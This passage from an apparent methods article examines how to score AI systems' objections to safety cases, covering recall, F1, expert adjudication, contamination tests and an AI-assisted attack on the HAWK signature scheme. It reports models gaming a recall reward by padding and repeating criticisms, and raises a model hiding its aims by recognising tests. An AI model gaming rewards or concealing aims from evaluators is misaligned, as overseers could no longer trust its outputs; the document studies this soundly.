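The unlisted findings need severity ratings too, because the experts rated only the objections they listed. Suppose that five of System B's 15 unlisted valid findings are also serious. Its total becomes 7*w* + 18, so with a weight of three System B wins by 39 to 36. Weighting only the listed objections would miss this lead.

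Raters may not agree on severity either. In Wu's study, the AI reviewer and the human review had the same severity label for only 42% of matched concerns. In 233 of the other 332 cases, the AI reviewer's label was more severe.

A weighted total also lets several small objections make up for missing a fatal one. With Wu's weights, finding three typing errors scores the same as finding that the tests used the wrong version of the software. In a safety argument, a single unresolved defeater can leave the main claim unsupported, so it's more useful to report recall on the most serious objections separately.

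### The case for keeping recall

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, reported recall but not precision because they had not tried to list every valid concern. They studied whether AI code reviewers do better when they can also see the record of how a coding agent wrote the program. To make the reference list, a language model compared 339 programs with reference solutions and identified 882 problems.

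Recall against a fixed list is easy to remeasure and can be stable. Luo and colleagues ran one set of reviews three times. Recall was 26.8%, 26.2% and 28.5% for reviewers that saw only the finished code, and 38.3%, 36.1% and 35.8% for reviewers that first turned the agent's record into a set of questions to investigate. The gap between the methods was several times larger than the variation between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The scores could still be biased, because every run used the same list.

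Recall is most informative when the list contains serious flaws that experts have confirmed. If an AI system misses one of these flaws, finding other valid objections doesn't make up for it. The system has missed at least as many valid objections in total as it missed confirmed ones on the list. System B missed at least ten, even though it found 15 that weren't on the list.

Yang and colleagues' list of validated concerns included 38 about instructions that referred to things that had never existed in the project. The three AI tools they tested caught none of them. Even if all the tools' other comments were excellent, a project that relied on these tools would have had no protection against this kind of error.

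Measuring recall separately on serious flaws can also reveal differences that don't appear in overall recall. Luo and colleagues identified 51 problems that directly explained why a program had failed its tests. Reviewers that read only the messages in the agent's record found 29.0% of all listed problems, nearly as many as the 30.4% found by reviewers that turned the full record into questions. On the 51 critical problems, the message-only reviewers found 30.8% and the question-based reviewers found 40.4%. That gap amounts to only about five problems, so the result needs confirmation on a longer list.

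### Training a system to maximise recall

Rewarding a system only for recall encourages it to list as many findings as it can, because an extra finding can never lower recall and longer outputs tend to have higher recall.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, saw this happen when they trained models to criticise and compare pairs of AI-written answers. They first rewarded a model according to how many of the human critics' points it reproduced. The model learned to write too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its performance on separate benchmarks got worse.

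Recall had looked like a good measure before the training began. Wang and colleagues had tested several automatic ways to tell whether a model's critique was correct, using 49 hand-labelled examples. The most accurate method measured recall against all of the human critics' points and agreed with 46 of the 49 labels. A score can work well on output that wasn't optimised for it but fail once a model is trained to maximise it.

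*Sphinx* (2026), which describes a method for training AI code reviewers, identifies a similar risk with checklists. A longer comment is likely to satisfy more checklist items, so the reward can encourage long-winded reviews.

An obvious remedy is to reward precision as well, for example with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. In terms of the sets, it is

F1 = 2 × |*O* ∩ *R*| / (|*O*| + |*R*|).

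Wang and colleagues switched to F1, where every extra finding increases the denominator, so padding lowers the score. F1 gave better results than rewarding only the final choice between the two answers. In long training runs, though, a model learned to repeat identical criticisms, so they had to instruct the scoring model to check for repetition.

F1 also penalises discoveries, because a valid objection that the experts didn't list lowers the score as much as an invalid one. System B's F1 is 2 × 10 / (30 + 20), or 0.40. If it withheld its 15 valid unlisted objections and kept its five invalid ones, its F1 would rise to 2 × 10 / (15 + 20), or 0.57. Training on this score would teach System B to stop reporting the weaknesses that the experts overlooked.

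## Judging whether an unlisted objection is valid

Before an evaluator can credit System B for its 15 valid unlisted objections, someone has to establish that they are valid. This is harder than matching, because judges have to answer several questions about each objection and even experts often disagree.

### Correct, important and supported

Suppose an AI system objects that cold weather will shorten the drone's flight. The objection is correct if the drone will fly in the cold but the endurance test took place in warm weather. It matters if the loss of charge could use up the safety margin, which is unlikely for a drone that normally lands with 60% of its charge left. It is supported if the system cites the flight plan and the test log, which an engineer can check.

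An objection without evidence can still identify a real weakness, but an engineer has to spend time looking for the evidence. An evaluator counting valid findings should therefore include unsupported objections that turn out to be right, and report the quality of support separately.

Gohar and Lutz, like the GPT-4 Turbo team, asked the weaker question of whether an objection is "reasonable". The cold-weather objection is reasonable for almost any drone, even one used only in a heated warehouse, so a judge could approve it without reading the safety case. Such ratings can screen out nonsense, but they don't show that a particular argument has the weakness the objection describes.

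### How scientists rated 2,960 criticisms

The best evidence on judging validity comes from reviews of research papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could read each paper's supplementary files, run its code and search the web, though the researchers blocked sites that might hold the published paper or its reviews.

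The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism. They first decided whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, and were told to answer no if they had even slight doubt. If it was correct, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the evidence was sufficient. A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, rated significant rather than marginally significant, and supported by sufficient evidence.

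The table shows how many ratings remained after each step. Some papers had ratings from two scientists, so the table counts ratings rather than separate criticisms. The last column gives every paper equal weight. A scientist also chose the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

| Reviewer | Ratings | Correct | Also significant | Also well supported | Average share passing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
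| Top-rated human | 1,139 | 1,066 | 570 | 544 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 833 | 716 | 272 | 244 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 384 | 260 | 259 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 402 | 261 | 260 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 380 | 249 | 236 | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is too large to put down to chance (*p* = 0.009), but the smaller leads of the other two models are not. Averaged over papers, 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of the top-rated human's. The AI reviewers made up for this because more of their correct criticisms were significant.

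Part of that advantage comes from the instructions. The researchers asked each AI reviewer for at most five important criticisms, while the human reviewers had no limit and often included minor points. This limit probably raises the share of AI criticisms that pass all three tests, because it compares an AI reviewer's best five points with everything a human wrote down, although the researchers call it a stricter bar for AI. The top-rated humans supplied about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did.

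### Criticisms that no human raised

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, nearly the same as the 84.4% for criticisms that did match. The evidence was equally good in both groups. The unlisted criticisms were somewhat less important, and 48.1% of them passed all three tests, compared with 54.8% of the matched ones.

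These figures give the share *v* of unlisted findings that are valid, which precision against a list leaves unknown. It is 0.82 if valid means correct and 0.48 if it means passing all three tests. Precision against the human reviews was 74%. This underestimated correctness, since 84% of all the AI criticisms were correct (0.74 × 0.844 + 0.26 × 0.818), and overestimated usefulness, since only 53% passed all three tests (0.74 × 0.548 + 0.26 × 0.481).

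The two groups may be less similar than they appear. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and its measured error rates imply that about 40% of the human–AI pairs it called the same were actually different. Some of the "matched" criticisms must therefore have been unlisted, which would make any difference in quality look smaller. The study's estimate of 26%, which corrects for such errors, still has a confidence interval from 16% to 35%.

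Some of the unlisted points came from work that human reviewers tend to skip. In 28 comments, the scientists praised AI reviewers for inspecting a paper's code, and one scientist said that doing this regularly would take too much time. An expert who judges such a point has to do the same work or accept the AI system's claim without checking it.

### Why 3% and 25.8% describe the same overlap

The study reports that when each criticism from one human reviewer was paired with each criticism from another, about 3% of the pairs matched, and that one human reviewer recovered 25.8% of another's criticisms. The first figure is a share of all the pairs, while the second is a share of one reviewer's criticisms. Suppose two reviewers each make eight criticisms and have two in common. There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, and two of them match, or 3.1%. But each reviewer has recovered two of the other's eight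 criticisms, or 25%.

If one human's review were the reference list used to score another's, about three-quarters of the second reviewer's criticisms would be unlisted. Most of those would be correct, since the scientists accepted 79% of the points made by even the lowest-rated reviewers.

About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched, six times the human figure. This ratio exaggerates the difference because AI reviews were shorter. One shared criticism is one pair in 16 when each review makes four points, but only one in 64 when each makes eight. Multiplying the pair rate by the average review length adjusts for this. Each AI criticism had about 0.9 counterparts in another AI review (0.209 × 4.2), and each human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review (0.034 × 8.8). AI reviewers therefore overlapped about three times as much as humans, and some of the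 extra overlap may be because they were all looking for the most important problems.

If three AI systems raise the same objection, they may all have found a real weakness or all have made the same mistake, so a judge shouldn't count their agreement as three independent confirmations.

### Recurring mistakes by AI reviewers

The scientists could add comments to their ratings, and the researchers sorted 260 complaints about AI reviewers into 16 kinds. The five most common accounted for 189 of them:

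- ignoring what a field accepts as normal practice (54 comments);
- making demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46);
- claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it (37);
- repeating what the other AI reviewers had written (28);
- being vague or wordy, with no clear recommendation (24).

Commenting was optional, so the counts may not reflect how often each mistake occurred.

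On a particle physics paper, GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders could not reproduce the analysis because the authors had not published certain settings. The expert agreed that the settings were missing, but called the comment irrelevant because CERN keeps such details internal. On a paper about air pollution, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the authors had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper included the correction, with an equation and a description of the procedure.

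A judge can settle the air pollution complaint by reading the paper. The particle physics complaint is harder to settle, and a similar complaint about a safety argument would be harder still. An expert who dismisses an objection because everyone in the industry works that way may be right, or may be defending a practice the industry ought to change. It is useful to have judges record whether they rejected an objection because of the facts or because of custom.

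### How often two experts agree

Pairs of scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases, on evidence in 88.0% and on significance in 59.9%. But Cohen's kappa for correctness was only 0.28.

Kappa is low here because the scientists marked 89% of the criticisms correct. Two people who each marked 89% correct at random would agree in 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of cases. The observed agreement was 85.8%, so kappa is (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803), or 0.28.

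The researchers therefore preferred a different measure, Gwet's AC1. For a yes-or-no question, it estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of yes answers. Here π is 0.89, so chance agreement is about 0.20 and AC1 is 0.82. On a common interpretive scale, the same ratings show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

Neither statistic measures how often a second expert would agree with a rejection. Both scientists called 743 of the criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and they split on the other 129. When one scientist called a criticism correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, but when one called it incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time (72 of 201 such ratings). An evaluator who relies on one expert to filter out bad objections will discard many that a second expert would have kept.

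### Ratings of AI-generated defeaters

Evidence from assurance cases is thinner and comes mainly from the two reviewers' ratings of 171 GPT-4 defeaters that Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed (the counts for the two cases, 75 and 97, add up to 172). The reviewers' agreement (kappa) on the "what", "where" and "why" parts was 0.38, 0.44 and −0.02 in the cruise control case, and 0.17, 0.33 and 0.15 in the collider case.

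The lowest figure can be worked out from the published counts. For the "why" part of the 75 cruise control defeaters, one reviewer gave the top rating 55 times, the middle rating 19 times and the bottom rating once. The other gave them 50, 24 and 1 times. Expected agreement by chance is

(55 × 50 + 19 × 24 + 1 × 1) / 75² = 3,207 / 5,625 ≈ 0.57.

The reviewers agreed on 42 defeaters, or 0.56, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or −0.02.

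Skewed ratings explain only part of the low kappa. If both reviewers had split their ratings evenly between the top and middle levels, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 56% agreement would still have given a poor kappa of 0.12. The ratings have an AC1 of 0.44, the same as the Nature-family scientists' ratings of significance. Agreeing on why a defeater matters may be about as hard as agreeing on how important a scientific criticism is.

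The top rating meant "specific and reasonable", so better agreement would not have shown that the defeaters were valid. For example, GPT-4's objection that the collider relies entirely on its beam loss monitors to detect dangerous losses received the top rating for both "what" and "where". Reviewers could give those ratings without checking whether the collider could detect such losses another way.

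### A classifier trained on agreement

Rohlinger and colleagues trained their rating software almost entirely on defeaters that the two reviewers had rated the same, then tested it mostly on ones they had rated differently. This test can't show whether the software is right, because nobody knows the right answer for a disputed defeater. The researchers report that their method improved agreement by about 40%. On the disputed cruise control defeaters, for example, kappa for the "why" part was −0.09 and 0.10 between the software and each reviewer, compared with −0.50 between the two reviewers.

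The −0.50 is so low because the researchers had selected defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed. A program that gave every defeater the top rating would have a kappa of exactly 0 with each reviewer, which would look like an even bigger improvement. The software came close to doing this, giving the top rating to 47 of the 50 collider defeaters for "what" and to 46 for "why". Its agreement with the reviewers clearly exceeded chance only for the "what" part of the cruise control defeaters, where its kappa was 0.34 with each reviewer.

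Rohlinger and colleagues also report an average F1 score of 0.84 for matching the reviewers' ratings overall. The same software scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against each reviewer separately. The researchers probably calculated the higher score by counting a match with either reviewer as correct, which is easy to achieve when one reviewer chose the middle rating and the other chose the top.

A fairer test would hold back some of the agreed defeaters, including enough with low ratings, and compare the software with a program that always gives the top rating. For disputed defeaters, the researchers would need new experts to examine the systems and decide who was right. Disagreement may also mean that a defeater is ambiguous or that the safety case lacks the information needed to judge it, and software that gives consistent ratings would hide this.

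### A sound procedure for adjudication

Judges should not know who raised an objection. In the Nature-family study, the rating sheets labelled the AI reviews, and the AI criticisms were also recognizable by their headings and quotations. The scientists may have rated them more harshly because they came from an AI, or more favourably because they looked polished. To prevent this, an assistant who takes no part in the judging can rewrite every finding in the same plain format.

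The judges should also see the expert's findings, mixed in with the AI system's, so that the two rejection rates can be compared. If the judges reject a fifth of each, the AI system did no worse than the expert on this measure. Mixing the findings can also help catch errors in the reference list.

Every finding should include its reasoning and scope. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form for recording defeaters. The form records which claim or evidence the defeater challenges, why the challenge matters, what it assumes, how severe it is, and which component and operating conditions it concerns. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that nobody can properly evaluate a challenge that has no rationale, or disprove one that has no defined scope.

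One of their cards concerns a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably identifies nearby airborne hazards, and the defeater is that its sensors sometimes disagree, for instance in radar clutter, so that it alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, which a judge could verify from flight records. The card also lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit. A judge would want to ask about that, because a 1.6-second delay is within the limit unless it comes on top of the normal response time. A judge could not have checked a vaguer defeater, such as "the sensors may be unreliable".

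The form also records the defeater's source and the people or tools that contributed to it. These details are useful in a permanent record, but blind judges shouldn't see them until they have finished. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards help people judge defeaters, and they warn that developers could fill the cards with minor issues to make a safety case look well examined.

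Because one expert's rejection is weak evidence, at least three judges should rate each finding. They need access to the full safety case and its supporting documents, and should record their answers and reasons before discussing them. As in the Nature-family study, they can first decide whether the finding is correct, then whether it matters, and finally whether it is supported.

Judges also need an "undecided" option. Suppose an AI system produces 20 unlisted findings, and the judges accept nine, reject six and can't decide on five. The share that is valid lies between 45% (9/20) and 70% (14/20). Forcing the judges to choose would produce a single figure but hide how much of it was guesswork. If two systems' ranges overlap, the evaluator has not shown that one is better.

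The Nature-family scientists averaged about seven minutes per rating, including reading the paper. At that rate, three judges could each rate 50 objections in about 18 hours of combined work. A safety case with hundreds of supporting documents would take longer, and much of the extra time would go to the first reading.

### Language models as judges of validity

Evaluators would save most of this effort if a language model could do the judging. In the Nature-family study, researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 908 criticisms that two experts had rated. The models agreed with one expert about correctness in 82% to 88% of cases, and the other expert agreed with that expert in 85.8%. The researchers conclude that the models perform about as well as human experts.

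The comparison is less impressive than it looks because a judge that approved every criticism would have agreed with the experts 89% of the time on average, more often than any of the models did and more often than the experts agreed with each other. A judge needs to be able to pick out the incorrect criticisms. Among the criticisms on which both experts agreed, GPT-5.4 rejected 23 of the 36 incorrect ones, but also 41 of the 743 correct ones. An evaluator who discarded everything it rejected would lose nearly two correct criticisms for every incorrect one removed.

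GPT-5.4's most common error was to reject a criticism because the paper partly dealt with it. For example, a reviewer asked the authors to report sample sizes consistently. GPT-5.4 judged this criticism incorrect because the paper usually reported them, but both experts agreed with the reviewer. This error would be dangerous in a safety review, where developers have often dealt with part of a problem and the objection concerns the rest.

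GPT-5.4 also sometimes accepted false criticisms that used precise technical language. The researchers suggest that it favours AI-written criticisms, since AI systems wrote ten of the 13 incorrect ones it accepted. But AI systems also wrote most of the incorrect criticisms. Based on the published counts, it accepted ten of 25 incorrect AI criticisms (40%) and three of 11 incorrect human ones (27%). This difference is consistent with the researchers' suggestion, but the numbers are too small to establish a bias.

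Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because they may all agree and still apply a different standard from the experts'. On significance, the three models agreed with one another far more (AC1 of 0.83 to 0.88) than with the experts (0.43 to 0.55).

A benchmark built by the same researchers shows the effect of such a standard. In it, a language model judges new reviews of 78 of the 82 papers. The scientists had passed 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three tests, but the model judge passed 89%. The share rose from 53% to 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, and only from 50% to 53% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The model judged different reviews, but its instructions were also more lenient. The scientists had to reject a criticism if they had any doubt about it, whereas the model was told to accept it if the core concern was sound, even if a supporting detail was wrong. The three AI reviewers kept their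 order, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini grew from 10 points to about 36.

The direct evidence on assurance cases comes from older models. In *LLMs as Judges*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four published cases and scored them on four criteria, such as how well the argument withstands criticism. Their average scores were similar, but Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The models judged whole cases, so these results don't show how well they would judge single objections.

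In a safety case for a pump that delivers pain medication, two claims had the same label, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. The models also criticised evidence in non-public documents that the researchers could not supply. A newer model might handle duplicate labels correctly, but no judge, human or AI, can tell whether a test report is adequate without seeing it.

The study had no published set of correct reviews to score against, so one assessor rated all the models' output. It concluded that people still have to refine AI reviews. For now, a language model is better suited to preparing an adjudication, for instance by finding an allegedly missing passage, than to deciding which objections to discard. In the Nature-family study, using GPT-5.4 to filter three human reviewers' criticisms removed 64% of those that failed at least one of the three tests, but also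 42% of those that passed them all.

### Facts that can settle an objection

Evaluators can check some objections directly. If an AI system objects that the drone's endurance test used a different battery model, they can compare the test report with the parts list. If it objects that headwinds will use up the charge, an engineer can calculate the extra power needed. If it objects that the low-battery alarm fails in the cold, someone can test the drone in a freezer. Evaluators should check these objections rather than ask for opinions, because even three experts who agree may be wrong about what a document contains.

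Other objections rest on judgement. Suppose the developers tested the drone on 50 flights in a desert, and a reviewer objects that this is too little evidence for flights over a city. People may agree on the number of flights and on how deserts differ from cities, yet disagree about whether the evidence is enough. More flights would strengthen the evidence, but there is no particular number at which the reviewer would be proved right or wrong.

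Many objections to safety arguments about frontier AI are easier to support than to refute. A developer might argue that its model has no hidden aims because extensive tests found none. A reviewer might object that the model could recognise a test and behave differently. Researchers can look for signs of this. Finding them would support the objection, but finding none would not refute it, because a model able to hide its aims might also hide that it had recognised the test.

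Judges can still narrow such a dispute by checking whether the tests have the gap the reviewer describes and whether the main claim depends on those tests. They can also ask each side what evidence would change its mind. If a disagreement remains, the evaluator should report how the judges split and leave the finding undecided, but the developers still have to respond to it.

Counting undecided findings as wrong would reward systems for raising only objections that are easy to check. A system that found ten incorrect version numbers would then score higher than one whose objection was that the tests might not detect a dangerous model at all.

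## Telling discovery from reproduction

Once judges have accepted an unlisted objection as valid, it is tempting to call it a discovery. But an objection can be missing from one body of knowledge and well known in another, so an evaluator who calls it new has to say what it is new to. It may be:

- new to the list, if the expert who wrote the reference list left it out;
- new to the documentation, if the system's developers have not recorded it in their safety case, hazard analyses or test reports;
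- new to a second panel, if other experts who review the same argument independently don't raise it;
- new to the published record, if it appears in no paper, standard, accident report or news story.

### The attacking birds

ChatGPT's suggestion that a drone might run down its battery dodging attacking birds was new to the list. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues tested only whether suggestions were new to the list.

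Their test didn't involve the drone's documentation. If the flight manual already had an instruction for pilots to land when birds approach, the developers knew about the objection and may have had an answer to it. This is common. In the collider case, CERN's public documents already addressed most of the analysts' defeaters, at least partly.

No second panel reviewed the battery claims either, but a panel that included a coastal drone pilot might well have mentioned birds. In the summer of 2024, shorebirds defending their nests repeatedly swarmed the drones New York City used to look for sharks and struggling swimmers, forcing pilots to ground them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The drones may protect swimmers from sharks*.

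The hazard had been described in print years before ChatGPT's release. The Christian Science Monitor's *Angry eagle attacks UAV* (2015) described how an eagle knocked an Australian operator's drone out of the sky. A scientific paper, *Bird interactions with drones* (2017), listed safety around large birds of prey as an area for research.

However, these reports are about birds hitting drones, and the objection is about battery charge. Perhaps nobody had written that evading birds could leave a drone unable to finish its mission, so the application of a known fact to this claim may be new. Novelty therefore also depends on how precisely one describes an objection. Almost no objection is new if it is described as "the mission may use more energy than planned", but almost any objection to a confidential safety case is new if described in enough detail, because few people have seen the case.

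The drone's engineers have little reason to care whether a hazard is new to the published record, since one they overlooked is worth fixing even if a newspaper reported it in 2015. Novelty matters more to someone asking whether AI systems can find weaknesses that nobody has yet understood, and the bird hazard is not evidence that they can.

### Where a matched finding comes from

Conversely, a matched finding may be more than a reproduction. If an AI works out an objection from the design of the system being assessed, it has done the same thing as the expert. But it may instead have recalled the objection from its training data, as Graydon and Lehman suspected of models tested on published cases, or written something general enough to fit any system.

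For example, the expert doubted whether a 10 MHz signal is the right one to monitor in the collider's loops. An AI system could infer from a description of the loops that other equipment might produce a similar signal, or it could reproduce the published case from memory. It could also write "the monitored signal may not be the right one", which applies to anything that monitors a signal. A judge who only compares texts might accept all three objections as matches.

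Some of the GPT-4 defeaters that Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed are very general. One said that the effectiveness of a car's "black box" radar and machine learning system was uncertain, because nobody can predict or prevent failures in a system without understanding how it works inside. The reviewers called the flaw generic but gave the reason their top rating, although it would apply to any product with a neural network. The reason behind the defeater about the collider's beam loss monitors was that the case assumed they would always give timely warnings. The reviewers rated this reason generic, and the same could be said of any sensor.

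A model's recall can be useful. A battery expert also learned from books that cold reduces a battery's capacity, and that knowledge will help with the next drone, but a memorised list of objections to one published case will not. The concern is *contamination*, meaning that the test case or its answers were in the model's training data.

### Tests for contamination and generic objections

An evaluator can change the test and see what happens to the matches. In the simplest circumstances, the results would be as follows.

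| Change | Reasoned from the documents | Recalled from published answers | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an unpublished case | Matches continue | Matches disappear | Matches continue |
| Alter a detail so that an objection no longer applies | Objection disappears | Objection remains | Objection remains |
| Remove the documentation | Objection disappears | Objection remains | Objection remains |

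No single change separates all three explanations, but an unpublished case combined with either of the others can.

The best unpublished case describes a system whose design is also unpublished. A new case about a famous system offers less protection against reproduction. The collider analysts, for example, worked from public papers and reports, so even if a model was trained before their case appeared, its training data could have included much of what the objections were about. A company's confidential case avoids this problem, as long as the AI developer doesn't train its next model on the prompts.

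It is cheaper to use cases published after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. If the model does better on older cases, it may have memorised them, but the older cases may also be easier. An earlier model whose cut-off precedes both sets of cases can serve as a control. Suppose the newer model's recall is 80% on the older cases and 55% on the newer ones, while the earlier model's is 50% and 45%. The estimated effect of memorisation is

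(80 − 55) − (50 − 45) = 20 percentage points.

This assumes that any difference in difficulty affects both models equally. If the newer model has improved most at the kinds of objection common in the older cases, some of the 20 points reflect skill. A cut-off also offers no protection if the model can search the web, so evaluators have to block the relevant pages or inspect the search records.

Altering details works even on a published case. Suppose an evaluator changes the case so that the drone navigates by camera and has no GPS receiver. ChatGPT's objection about the power needed to recover a lost GPS signal no longer applies, but there is a new objection that fog could blind the cameras and force a longer flight. The evaluator can count how many outdated objections the AI system still raises and how many of the new ones it finds. The evaluator has to make the change in every document,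 or the system may correctly report the inconsistency as a flaw. A system that repeats the GPS objection may have memorized the original case, but it may also have misread the new description.

Removing the design documentation from the prompt shows which objections depend on it. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues ran only the version without documentation, so ChatGPT cannot have taken any of its matches from it. The GPT-4 Turbo study compared prompts with and without a system description, but it scored whole answers and did not track which objections remained without the description. Evaluators should also disguise names and identifying details. A model trained on text about the collider could recognize it from a claim about a beam permit and a 10 MHz loop, even if the prompt includes nothing else.

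### How much a second panel would add

Suppose an AI system adds eight valid objections to an expert's list of 20, and a separate panel of experts, given the same documents and the same amount of time, adds 12. The AI system's eight then mainly show that the expert's list was incomplete. If five of them are also among the panel's 12, only three are new to the panel.

Without this baseline, an evaluator can't tell how unusual the AI system's contribution is, because people also raise many objections that their colleagues don't. In the study of papers from Nature-family journals, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched no human reviewer's, but human reviewers also raised only about a quarter of each other's criticisms.

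The panel must finish its list before seeing either the reference list or the AI output. CERN's engineers added only one entirely new defeater after reading the analysts' case, and a baseline that low would make any AI system look good. Asking experts afterwards whether they would have thought of the birds is also no use, since the birds seem obvious once somebody has mentioned them. Any panel objections that are not on the reference list then need the same blind adjudication as the AI system's.

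A small panel can't show that an objection is beyond human reviewers. If each expert has a chance *p* of raising it and the experts work independently, the chance that all *k* of them miss it is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each of five experts has a 20% chance of thinking of the birds, there is a 33% chance that none of them will. Even if each had a 45% chance, all five would miss the birds about one time in 20. A finding that is new to a panel of five may therefore be one that a sixth expert would raise.

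### Novelty scores based on embeddings

Comparing every finding with several bodies of knowledge takes time, so evaluators may want software to do it. Rohlinger and colleagues propose a novelty score as one measure of defeater quality. It uses embeddings from the language model BERT, and they define it as the "inverse of the minimum cosine similarity" between a defeater and the reference defeaters.

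This definition is wrong if taken literally. The minimum similarity is the finding's similarity to the reference defeater it resembles *least*. A copy of one listed defeater is usually quite unlike some other defeater on the list, so it can score as highly novel.

Suppose the list has three defeaters: the battery monitor may be inaccurate, headwinds may use up the charge, and cold may reduce the battery's capacity. These are invented similarities for two findings:

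| Finding | Similarity to monitor | Similarity to headwinds | Similarity to cold | 1 / minimum | 1 / maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the monitor defeater | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Attacking birds | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The published definition scores the copy as twice as novel as the birds. Reading "inverse" as one minus the similarity wouldn't help, since the copy would still score 0.80 and the birds 0.60. Using the maximum similarity, which compares each finding with its closest counterpart on the list, ranks them correctly.

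Using the minimum also means that adding to the expert's list can raise novelty scores, when a longer list should make it harder for a finding to count as new. If the expert adds an unrelated defeater with a similarity of 0.10 to both findings, both scores rise to 10.

The wording may be a slip, because the minimum *distance* to a reference defeater would have been a sensible choice, and it corresponds to the maximum similarity. It doesn't affect the published results, since Rohlinger and colleagues report no novelty scores. Their rating software instead uses a defeater's average similarity to the elements of the assurance case, and they treat a high average as a sign of relevance and a low one as a sign of novelty. An objection that has nothing to do with the case would therefore count as highly novel, and no defeater could score well on both relevance and novelty, although the most useful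 objections have both.

A corrected score would still measure only how much a finding's wording differs from the list's. It couldn't show whether the point is valid or whether it already appears in the documentation or the published record. Its best use is probably to find the closest listed defeater for each finding so that a person can compare the two.

### The attack on HAWK

Cryptography offers a much clearer case of discovery. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one of the company's researchers, had found a better attack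 in about 60 hours. The researcher was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling its parameters would have restored the lost security but made it uncompetitive.

Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain how the attack works. A HAWK secret key is a matrix *B*, and the public key is *Q* = *B*\**B*, where *B*\* is a mirrored version of *B* called its conjugate transpose. Anyone who finds a matrix that gives the same *Q* can forge signatures. The entries of *B* are built from powers of a complex number ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ throughout *B* gives another matrix, τ(*B*), and the attack looks for

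*V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*).

An attacker who doesn't know *B* can't calculate *V* directly. But *V* satisfies a set of equations that anyone can write down from *Q*, and the solutions form a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. *V* is among the shortest vectors in this lattice, so the attacker can search the lattice for it. This search is far faster than the best earlier attack because the lattice has half as many dimensions as the one that attack searched. An attacker who finds *V* can use it to uncover a hidden symmetry and construct a working key from that symmetry.

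The attack's validity was easy to check because people could run it. Straznickas and Weis recovered working keys for two public keys of HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target. They signed a message with each recovered key, and HAWK's reference software accepted the signatures. Anyone with a large server and a few hours can repeat this without trusting the AI's reasoning. The full-sized versions remain impractical to attack, so for those the claim depends on the mathematical proof.

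Other results in cryptography are harder to verify. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption method. Nobody can run that attack in full, because it requires about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Human experts make mistakes in this kind of work too. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted an attack on HAWK in June. Within ten days they reported that they had miscounted some of the mathematical objects involved, and that their main algorithm therefore appeared to be much slower than they had thought.

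Novelty was also unusually easy to establish. HAWK's designers had published how many elementary operations the best known attack needed, which for HAWK-512 was about 2¹⁵⁰. The new attack needs at most 2¹⁰⁸, so it can't be a restatement of the old one. The reviewers were in effect a large second panel with a strong incentive to publish any attack they found. If a model could have memorised an attack this good, the specialists following the competition would probably have known about it.

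Those specialists can also identify which part of the attack was new. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that knowing an extra symmetry of the lattice would halve the scheme's bits of security, but they had no such symmetry and concluded that HAWK was unaffected. Mythos Preview found an extra symmetry, whereas every comparable earlier method that Straznickas and Weis know of used only complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. The rest of the attack adapts published techniques. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for helping them credit these techniques properly, which they say is harder with AI assistance.

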